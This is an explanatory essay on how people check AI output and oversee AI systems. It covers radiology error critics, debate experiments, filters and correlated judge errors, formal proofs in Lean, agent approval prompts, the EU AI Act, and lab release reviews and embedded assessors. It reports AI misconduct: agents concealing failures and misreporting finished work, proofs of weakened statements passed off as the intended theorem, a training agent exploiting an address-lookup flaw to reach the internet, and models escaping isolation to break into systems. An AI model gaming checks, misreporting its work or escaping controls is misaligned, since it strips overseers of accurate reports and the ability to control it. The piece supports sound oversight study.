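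Both lawsuits now depend heavily on what the insurers promised. Cigna said in its plans that a medical director would decide, and UnitedHealth said in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would. An insurer that promised less might be harder to sue on this ground, even if its doctors reviewed claims no more carefully.

### Who pays for a wrong denial

An insurer that wrongly denies a claim usually saves money unless the patient appeals. By contrast, a hospital whose radiologist misses a cancer may face a malpractice claim, and a law firm that files false citations may face a fine.

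Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 test, 5% of patients appeal, and every appeal succeeds. If each appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle, it still saves an average of $317.50 per wrong denial. The saving would disappear only if more than half of the patients appealed. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, similarly told ProPublica that an insurer could deny everything and "see which ones come back on appeal". He wasn't involved in developing PXDX, so his comment is evidence of the incentive, not of Cigna's intentions.

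Insurers also have reasons to avoid wrong denials. Angry members complain to regulators and to the employers who choose the insurer, and some sue. Cigna acknowledged in its presentation on the nerve test that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but added the test to the PXDX list anyway. Muney argues that refusing unneeded care lowers costs for everyone, which is a fair defence only of correct denials.

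Insurers don't always have an incentive to deny claims. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, so a denial saves money for the employer, not the insurer. According to the complaint against Cigna, the company funded the plans of five of the six patients, but Cigna has admitted only to administering the plans of those still in the case. In October 2026, six large employers, including Kraft Heinz and Ralph Lauren, sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it improperly approved claims and charged undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). If they are right, UnitedHealth let through errors that favoured approval, at the employers' expense.

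In both situations, the company that decides how carefully to check claims doesn't bear the consequences of most mistakes. A more accurate tool or better training for the doctors wouldn't change that. Medicare Advantage's automatic second review helps because patients don't have to pursue the case after the first appeal, but someone still has to file that appeal. An outside audit of randomly chosen denials would also cover patients who never appealed, and a penalty for each wrong denial it found would give the insurer a financial reason to catch its errors first.

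## Attempts to make checking keep pace with AI

A penalty for wrong denials would give an insurer a reason to check its claims, but its doctors would still need the time to do it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to catch more errors in the same reviewing time. Most of these use software to find errors or discard bad output before anyone reads it, and others change how people review.

### AI critics

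An AI critic reads output and points out possible errors, and a person decides which are real. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 800 emergency radiology reports from a hospital in Guangzhou. The critic, the language model DeepSeek-R1, flagged 207 of the reports. Two senior radiologists judged that 117 of the flags (56.5%) were true errors, most commonly omissions, and 90 were false alarms. The radiologists still found 17 of the false alarms useful, for example because they suggested a clearer conclusion.

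False alarms take up reviewing time. If a doctor needs a minute to settle each flag, 207 flags take about three and a half hours, or 1.8 minutes per true error. The fastest radiologist in the study took 109 seconds to proofread a report, so reading all 800 at that speed would take about 24 hours. The model therefore saves a lot of time even though nearly half its flags are wrong, but only if nobody reads the other 593 reports. Shen and colleagues didn't count the errors in those, so their estimate that 14.6% of the 800 reports had errors is a minimum. The model also wasn't given the scans, so it couldn't detect a fracture that the radiologist had overlooked.

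The critic's flags were more often right in an earlier stage of the study, which used planted errors. Shen and colleagues planted 64 errors in 100 reports, and the critic, DeepSeek-R1, found 54 of them and raised five false alarms, so 91.5% of its flags were right. In the real reports, true errors were much rarer and false alarms were twice as common, at 11 per 100 reports. If the drafts improved so that errors became ten times rarer, and false alarms stayed as common, only about one flag in nine would be right. A reviewer who knew this might start to dismiss flags without checking them.

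Models have been fairly good at spotting errors in reports for some time. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors in a set of radiology reports, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists. In Wang and colleagues' test on reports from Kunming, Qwen3 found more errors than any of three radiologists. Better displays can also help people use what the software finds. *ExCritique* (2026) describes an interface that shows AI-written explanations alongside automatic quality scores. In a short timed task, participants found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool.

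An AI critic can also make reviewers less independent of each other. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people rated a research paper after seeing the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original ratings at the ICLR conference were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to tell whether the critique corrected some odd ratings or led all four people to overlook whatever it had missed. One participant, who went back to the manuscript, worried that the critique could be biased.

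### Arguments for both sides

Debate is meant to protect the reviewer from a one-sided critic. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge the work of AI systems that know more or work faster than they do.

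Early results on debate were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer, provided the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that such debates also helped weaker AI judges. But when the debaters had no hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly (Kenton and colleagues, 2024).

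A simpler method, letting people chat with a language model about difficult questions, had looked more promising. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who did this outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest that participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't.

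A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can outperform both the model and themselves working alone, without really checking the model's answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions. By deferring on the rest, the person gets 20% + (80% × 60%) = 68% right. The advantage disappears once a better model also gets that 20% right.

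Recchia and colleagues found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This fits their explanation, though people may also have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation doesn't account for why people with the model also did better on a reading comprehension test. People's own knowledge therefore probably explains only some of the earlier success.

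In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they made their own guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers.

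Participants' accuracy improved from 55% to 71%, but accepting all the model's answers would have given them 75%. They were right in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers. In 40 of those 72 cases, participants had noticed the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the right answer from its replies. Errors would be harder to catch this way if the model were consistent.

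Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy (73% with them, 69% without). It did help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions of the same kinds. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

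GPT-4's list of research questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who did the research without any AI also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's questions were likely to be useful, so better questions might have helped.

Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it even when it was wrong, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They may have counted every true detail they confirmed as support for the conclusion. A lawyer makes the same mistake by confirming that a case exists and then trusting the brief's description of it. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, so their results are only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

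Carro and colleagues got a better result with a full debate. They asked people about scientific and technological subjects most of them didn't know well, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements over three rounds. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve with a single adviser assigned to one side (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

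Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so most people couldn't safely rely on one such judge. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. In a larger sample of people who had read a debate, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. An organization could accept those and send the rest to an expert, though a quarter of the accepted judgments would still be wrong.

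Debate would be faster with a cheap model as the judge instead of a human, but tests of this gave inconsistent results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. It is also unclear whether debate can keep up with better AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of four oversight methods, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

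### Filtering before expert review

Some AI systems produce far more solutions to a problem than experts can read, and very few are right. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a filter for this situation that rejects as many bad solutions as possible while losing no more than a set share of the good ones, such as 5%. Experts then read whatever is left. Without a limit on lost good solutions, a filter could look highly accurate by rejecting everything.

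The filter, OSVerify, splits checking into two steps. In the first, a language model searches for errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in smaller and smaller pieces. The second step checks separately whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if even one such error is confirmed. This design relies on the difference Christiano pointed out between finding a flaw and confirming one.

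The alternative is voting, where a model judges the whole solution many times and the filter rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. More votes help only up to a point, because a model that can't detect an error will keep missing it.

The number of solutions an expert has to read for each good one is:

solutions read per good one = 1 + (bad solutions passed ÷ good solutions passed)

On a set of competition mathematics problems, voting rejected 38% of bad solutions at the 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 70%, and a version with extra training rejected 90%. Suppose there are 2,000 solutions, 20 of them good, and the filter keeps 19 of those. At those rates, to find the 19 good solutions, the expert would also have to read about 1,220 bad ones with voting, 590 with OSVerify, or 210 with the version given extra training.

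Nie and colleagues found that OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer bad solutions than voting did, averaged over all their tests, and 57% fewer with the extra training. The reductions were smaller on research-level problems, at 34% and 41% with the same underlying model. They also ran the filter on 11 mathematics papers released by OpenAI and found mistakes in every one.

A user can't be sure the filter will stay within the 5% limit on new problems. Nie and colleagues set the filter using solutions they knew to be right or wrong. In a new field, someone would have to grade a sample first, and good solutions there may look different. A strict limit can also make the filter useless. When the researchers allowed no losses, one untrained version rejected none of the bad competition solutions.

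Filtering also gives reviewers less extra time than one might expect from the percentages. If the number of solutions grows by 30% a year, cutting the reading by 57% delays an overload by about three years.

The method suits research better than medicine or insurance. A mathematician loses little if the filter passes a bad proof, since an expert will read it anyway. Most hospital reports are right, but if a hospital wants to leave some unread, the danger is in the bad ones that pass. It would need a filter that limits the share of errors it lets through, and it would have to measure that share by auditing the unread reports.

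### Second opinions from other models

A second AI can check the first one's work with little extra computation, and it may flag mistakes that the first one states with confidence. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how low a probability a second model gave to the words in that answer. For example, if the first model confidently dates America's entry into the Second World War to 1942, a second model that strongly favors 1941 will give the first model's answer a low probability.

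On multiple-choice exam questions, this surprise was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The experiment used only small models.

Combining many checkers can work better still. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, write many answers to each question. They then chose an answer by combining the scores of several imperfect checkers, giving more weight to the better checkers. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, about as often as those of o3-mini, a more expensive reasoning model. Their method for estimating how good each checker is assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently.

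That is often false. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges, made from five open models with two sets of instructions each, to pick the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship between their errors and 1 means they always err on the same items. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

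independent judges = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges, this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, so a unanimous vote of ten is much weaker evidence than it seems.

The problem was worse with stronger models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

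Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items, and the second judge would catch 92% of the first one's errors. If shared errors were 7.7 times as common, both would be wrong on about 5% of items, and the second judge would catch about 40% of the first one's errors.

Buying the second model from another company may not help. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors within a company, but it too found that more accurate models tend to make more of the same mistakes. Using a different type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and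 found that both tended to err on the same items. Some of these shared errors could be on questions where human raters also disagree.

Mixing strong and weak models made the group's judgments more independent, but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. The group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on the main test, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models from different companies. On a second test, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

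Anyone who wants to rely on agreement between models should first use items with known answers to measure how often the models are wrong on the same items. Disagreement is safer to use, because a person can review the items on which the models disagree without assuming that the others are correct.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument without overlooking the same errors as the AI. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, no matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. A person who trusts that program needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

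The proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, shows how much reading this can save. The problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, too, the two differ only in their signs, but the determinant is quick to compute, while the work in the best known method for the permanent grows exponentially (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). VP contains formulas that can be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, and VNP also contains formulas like the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the two classes are different.

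In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper presenting the proof is 70 pages long and the Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Less than four hours later, OpenAI released its own proof, which used a different approach and had 440,000 lines of Lean, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. No mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof by hand when it came out, but Lean had already checked every step, so mathematicians could accept the formal theorem before they understood why it was true.

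Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, far more than a referee could read. It rests on only three standard axioms, so the AI can't have simply assumed what it couldn't prove. Two independent programs also checked it, which protects against a bug in Lean.

None of these checks shows that the formal theorem means what people think it means. A formal statement of VP ≠ VNP, for example, could use the wrong formula. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. 新智元 points out that a proof covering those systems must use a formula other than the permanent there. A reader has to check that the formal statement does this.

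*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from basic calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum, meaning that at some point it is at least as high as everywhere else. One faulty Lean version omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false. Another requires only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. An AI could prove this version in one line and report that it had proved the theorem.

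A mistranslated statement is usually caught if it is false, because nobody can prove it, but a true one can go unnoticed. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that translates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong one. Lean also gives some undefined quantities a default value. For example, the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers is 0 in Lean, so a proof can go through even if the quantity it describes doesn't exist.

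Training or prompting an AI to get its proofs accepted can lead it to keep rewriting the statement until Lean accepts a proof, and it may end up with an easier theorem than the one intended. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) therefore recommends fixing the list of claims before any tool runs. Someone should then translate each formal statement literally back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. The paper also suggests removing a condition that should matter and running the check again, because a proof that still passes never used that condition.

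Software can do much of this work, but it can't settle every case. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful. They also warn that agreement between several AIs is no evidence of a correct translation, because the AIs may all misread a sentence in the same way. Sometimes the original sentence is ambiguous, and only its author knows what it was meant to say. In a small test, Eigner and colleagues split one ambiguous claim into two readings, and the software proved one and refuted the other.

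Many experts know the definitions behind a famous problem like VP ≠ VNP and have a reason to read its formal statement closely, but less famous results may not get that attention. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and only about 42% of their main results had Lean versions. Even if every result had one, someone would still have to compare hundreds of formal statements with the papers' claims.

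Formal proof helps the professions even less. No one can write axioms that prove a patient's scan shows no bleeding or that a test was medically necessary. A program could prove that an insurer's software applies a written policy correctly, but only if the policy is precise enough to formalize, and the proof wouldn't show that the patient's record is accurate.

### Changing how people review

Organizations can also change the conditions of review. Having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's is a common recommendation, but it does not reliably protect them from being misled. In the heatmap experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, altered ratings misled radiologists almost as often when they saw the rating after forming their own judgment. Participants in both of Recchia's experiments also recorded their own estimates before talking to the model, and in the first experiment,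 the odds they gave to its wrong answers roughly doubled afterward.

Recchia and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the model's answer first, so judging before seeing the answer may have helped somewhat. Judging first also leaves a record. If a hospital stores both the radiologist's first reading and the final one, it can later count how often the AI corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. But the radiologist then has to read every scan in full, which loses much of the time the AI was meant to save.

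Routinely planting errors can show which reviewers miss the most. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the four senior radiologists in the main comparison caught 72% to 94% of the planted errors, and the four residents caught 36% to 53%. A hospital with results like these could send its riskiest reports to the senior radiologists. Measuring a catch rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 planted errors per reviewer, or six weeks at two per working day. The hospital would also have to remove every planted error before the report reaches a patient.

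Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Its radiologists, working without AI on a set in which half the women had cancer, found more cancers than the original readers had in ordinary screening but cleared far fewer of the healthy women. Frequent planted errors could similarly lead reviewers to catch more mistakes and reject more correct work. Occasional planted errors would have a smaller effect on both.

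Smaller caseloads give reviewers more time for each item. The best evidence for them comes from research on patent examiners, whose work got worse when they had fewer hours per application. But time helps only if reviewers use it to look for errors. Recchia's freelancers had about 20 minutes per question and became more confident in wrong answers. Some had explicit permission to take longer, but few did.

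Halving each reviewer's caseload normally means hiring twice as many reviewers. A hospital could instead use the time AI saves to allow longer for each review. In the MASAI trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%, so radiologists in the AI group could have spent about 80% longer on each reading without working more hours than the control group. The trial didn't test whether they would have found more cancers that way.

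## Plans that rely on human approval of more capable AI

Reviewers can take more time over each decision only if they have few enough decisions to make. Plans for overseeing more capable AI differ widely in how many decisions they require. In some, a person approves an AI system's actions many times a day, while in others a committee makes a few decisions about each new model. The plans also differ in what people must judge, what they can see and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

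| Plan | What people judge | How often | What they see | Can they undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Whether to use, ignore or reverse a system's output | Depends on the system | The output and information about the system's limits | Depends on the use |
| Approval prompts for agents | Whether the agent may take a step | Often many times per task | Usually a short description of the step | Not if data has leaked or money is gone |
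| Review of AI-written code | Whether to accept a change | Once per change | The changed lines and test results | Usually, by restoring the old version |
| Release reviews in laboratories | Whether a model may go into wider use | A few times per model | The laboratory's own reports | Only partly, by withdrawing the model |
| Embedded assessors | Whether the laboratory's safety claims hold up | Once per assessment | Selected models, records and staff | Only if the finding comes in time |
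| AI-run alignment research | Whether results are sound and what they imply | Once per result, then overall | Papers and experiments, many of them by AI | Perhaps not, if a dangerous model goes into use |

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output and stop the system. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation.

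The article requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which it calls automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since faulty chatbot advice lowered the scores even of physicians who had taken an AI literacy course.

The power to override has a similar weakness, because it doesn't oblige anyone to review the decision. A Cigna medical director could presumably have refused any denial in a batch of fifty, but that power would have helped a patient only if the director had examined the case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) objects that rules like these list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

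Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. This comes closer to requiring a real review, but a strong resemblance may fool both people.

Overseers can also monitor a system's results over time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which someone tracks results over days or weeks and retrains or redesigns the system. Systemic oversight may reveal a decline that can't be seen in single scans, but it would come too late to help the first patients affected.

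Regulators have not yet shown how they will judge any of this. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Approving an agent's actions

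AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as web browsers and file systems. Before a risky step, an agent may ask the user for permission. The user typically sees a short description, such as the proposed command, and has to decide whether the step is safe and serves the task.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, to answer well the user would have to assess each step as an expert, keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions, and foresee side effects. Much of the necessary information is in the agent's reasoning, tool calls and exchanges with other agents, but these accumulate faster than people can read them. The agent's account may also be misleading, since agents sometimes conceal failures or give reasons for their actions that weren't the real ones.

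Users who face one request after another tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as "approval fatigue". If a user answers 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, they will see a harmful request about once every five working days. A user who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time.

Users rarely approve a harmful step by mistake, but the damage may be permanent. Mitchell and colleagues list agents deleting files, making unauthorized payments and publishing private data. Refusing a harmless step usually causes only a short delay. This difference is a reason to ask for approval mainly when a step can't be undone, so that users see fewer requests and take each one more seriously.

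Software can also choose which steps a person sees. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to run a program called Auto-Review, which refers potentially dangerous actions to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If such a program refers 10 of 200 actions, the user has less to read but can't catch a harmful action among the other 190.

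A rejection also has to stop the action. Jarmak distinguishes advisory reviews, which can record a rejection while the agent carries on, from effective gates, where a rejection prevents the next step from running. She recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. For example, a month of safely editing text files is little evidence that an agent should be allowed to make payments.

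Mitchell and colleagues propose building pauses into the software, rotating overseers, training people to recognize fatigue, and having them practice to preserve their skills. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

This position paper draws some of its evidence from developers' own accounts of tedious reviewing, and it doesn't measure what share of harmful requests people approve. It warns that poor oversight could reinforce itself, because model developers train on human feedback. If users approve harmful steps without reading them, and model developers treat those approvals as positive feedback, the next agent may take such steps more often.

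### Reviewing AI-written code

A code reviewer judges whether a proposed change does what it should without breaking anything else. The reviewer usually sees the changed lines and the results of automatic tests, and can run the program, which makes code one of the easier kinds of AI output to check. If a bad change gets through, a programmer can normally restore the old version, though that won't recover data that the bad version exposed.

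Good test results can give false reassurance. Jarmak warns that a reviewer may have no way to tell whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. An agent's claim to have finished is also weak evidence. In a set of 1,750 agent runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

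AI can also produce a lot of code to review. Stripe, a payments company, reportedly makes about 1,300 AI-written code changes a week. If each took 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 325 hours a week, or the full working time of about eight people.

Stripe's figure of 1,300 changes a week gives only the volume, and it would be the same however many defects reviewers missed. If 5% of the changes had a serious defect, reviewers who caught 90% of those 65 changes would let through six or seven a week, and reviewers who caught 50% would let through about 32.

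Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This figure measures involvement, which may range from writing a sentence of instructions to spending an afternoon rewriting the result. It doesn't measure how many defects the AI's code contained or how many remained. The other 12% of changes didn't necessarily go unreviewed, since someone may have read them carefully and found nothing to add.

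Either company could estimate a catch rate by planting defects or by tracking those that surface after review.

### Release reviews at OpenAI

AI laboratories also ask people to approve whole models. People may base this decision on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that AI companies and regulators could use them too.

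OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes going beyond release decisions and requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on its most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

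Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and use by outsiders. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards, 日本時事新聞 reports. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them. For releases, the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, according to OpenAI's 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

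These reviewers can spend far longer on a decision than someone answering an agent's prompts, but they depend on what others have measured and chosen to report. During training, models take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. OpenAI uses software to monitor all of its frontier models' output at this stage, so the reviewers' information is limited by the quality of those monitors and of the tests that staff have run.

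Letting staff use a model is a large step because the model leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves. If the review is wrong, the company can withdraw the model from staff but can't recall information the model has already sent elsewhere.

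People therefore have to keep watching after they approve. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the job.

OpenAI says it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps if staff had been struggling to shut the job down, but not if they had spent most of the time deciding whether to. A job now stops automatically when a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, so staff no longer have to make the decision in that case. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that all this monitoring adds 20% to the computing used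 during development.

Release reviews produce too few decisions for anyone to calculate a catch rate. If a committee approves ten models and none causes a disaster, the chance of a disaster per approval could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence and assuming each model carries the same risk. A dangerous model may do no visible harm for a long time, and a committee that holds back a safe model may never find out that it was wrong.

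### Outside assessors

A review just before public release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so a review before public release would never have covered it.

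Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for placing outsiders inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Outsiders who receive only the finished model can't examine those procedures.

Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own staff. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own subject:

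- Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during staff use, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
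- Transluce will spend six weeks on site studying how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's task resembles a second review, and how much it reveals depends partly on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme breaks the pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks what they will investigate is valuable.

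The publication rules matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers could know that evidence is missing but not what it showed.

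An assessor's report is also advisory, in Jarmak's sense, unless the company has committed to stopping when the findings are bad. Apollo's two reports could still influence the company, the public or a regulator, but they can prevent harm only if someone acts on them in time.

### Having AI do alignment research

AI companies may not have enough human researchers to work out how to make much more capable systems safe, especially if AI speeds up the development of its successors. One proposed solution is to have AI do the alignment research while people evaluate it. This fits Leike's view that such research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, supports the plan because he thinks an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence and would help people build one.

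The human role would shrink over time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an early stage in which people choose the research questions, interpret the results and decide whether the next model is safe. Later, AI would propose the research questions and write more of the safety assessments, and people would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

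Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its contents, or find out who wrote it and how. People usually do some of both. A researcher reading a colleague's paper considers the argument, but also relies on knowing that the colleague was probably trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that this is harder to know about an AI, which may have learned to please its evaluators. People might therefore have to check an AI's paper more thoroughly than a colleague's to be equally confident in it.

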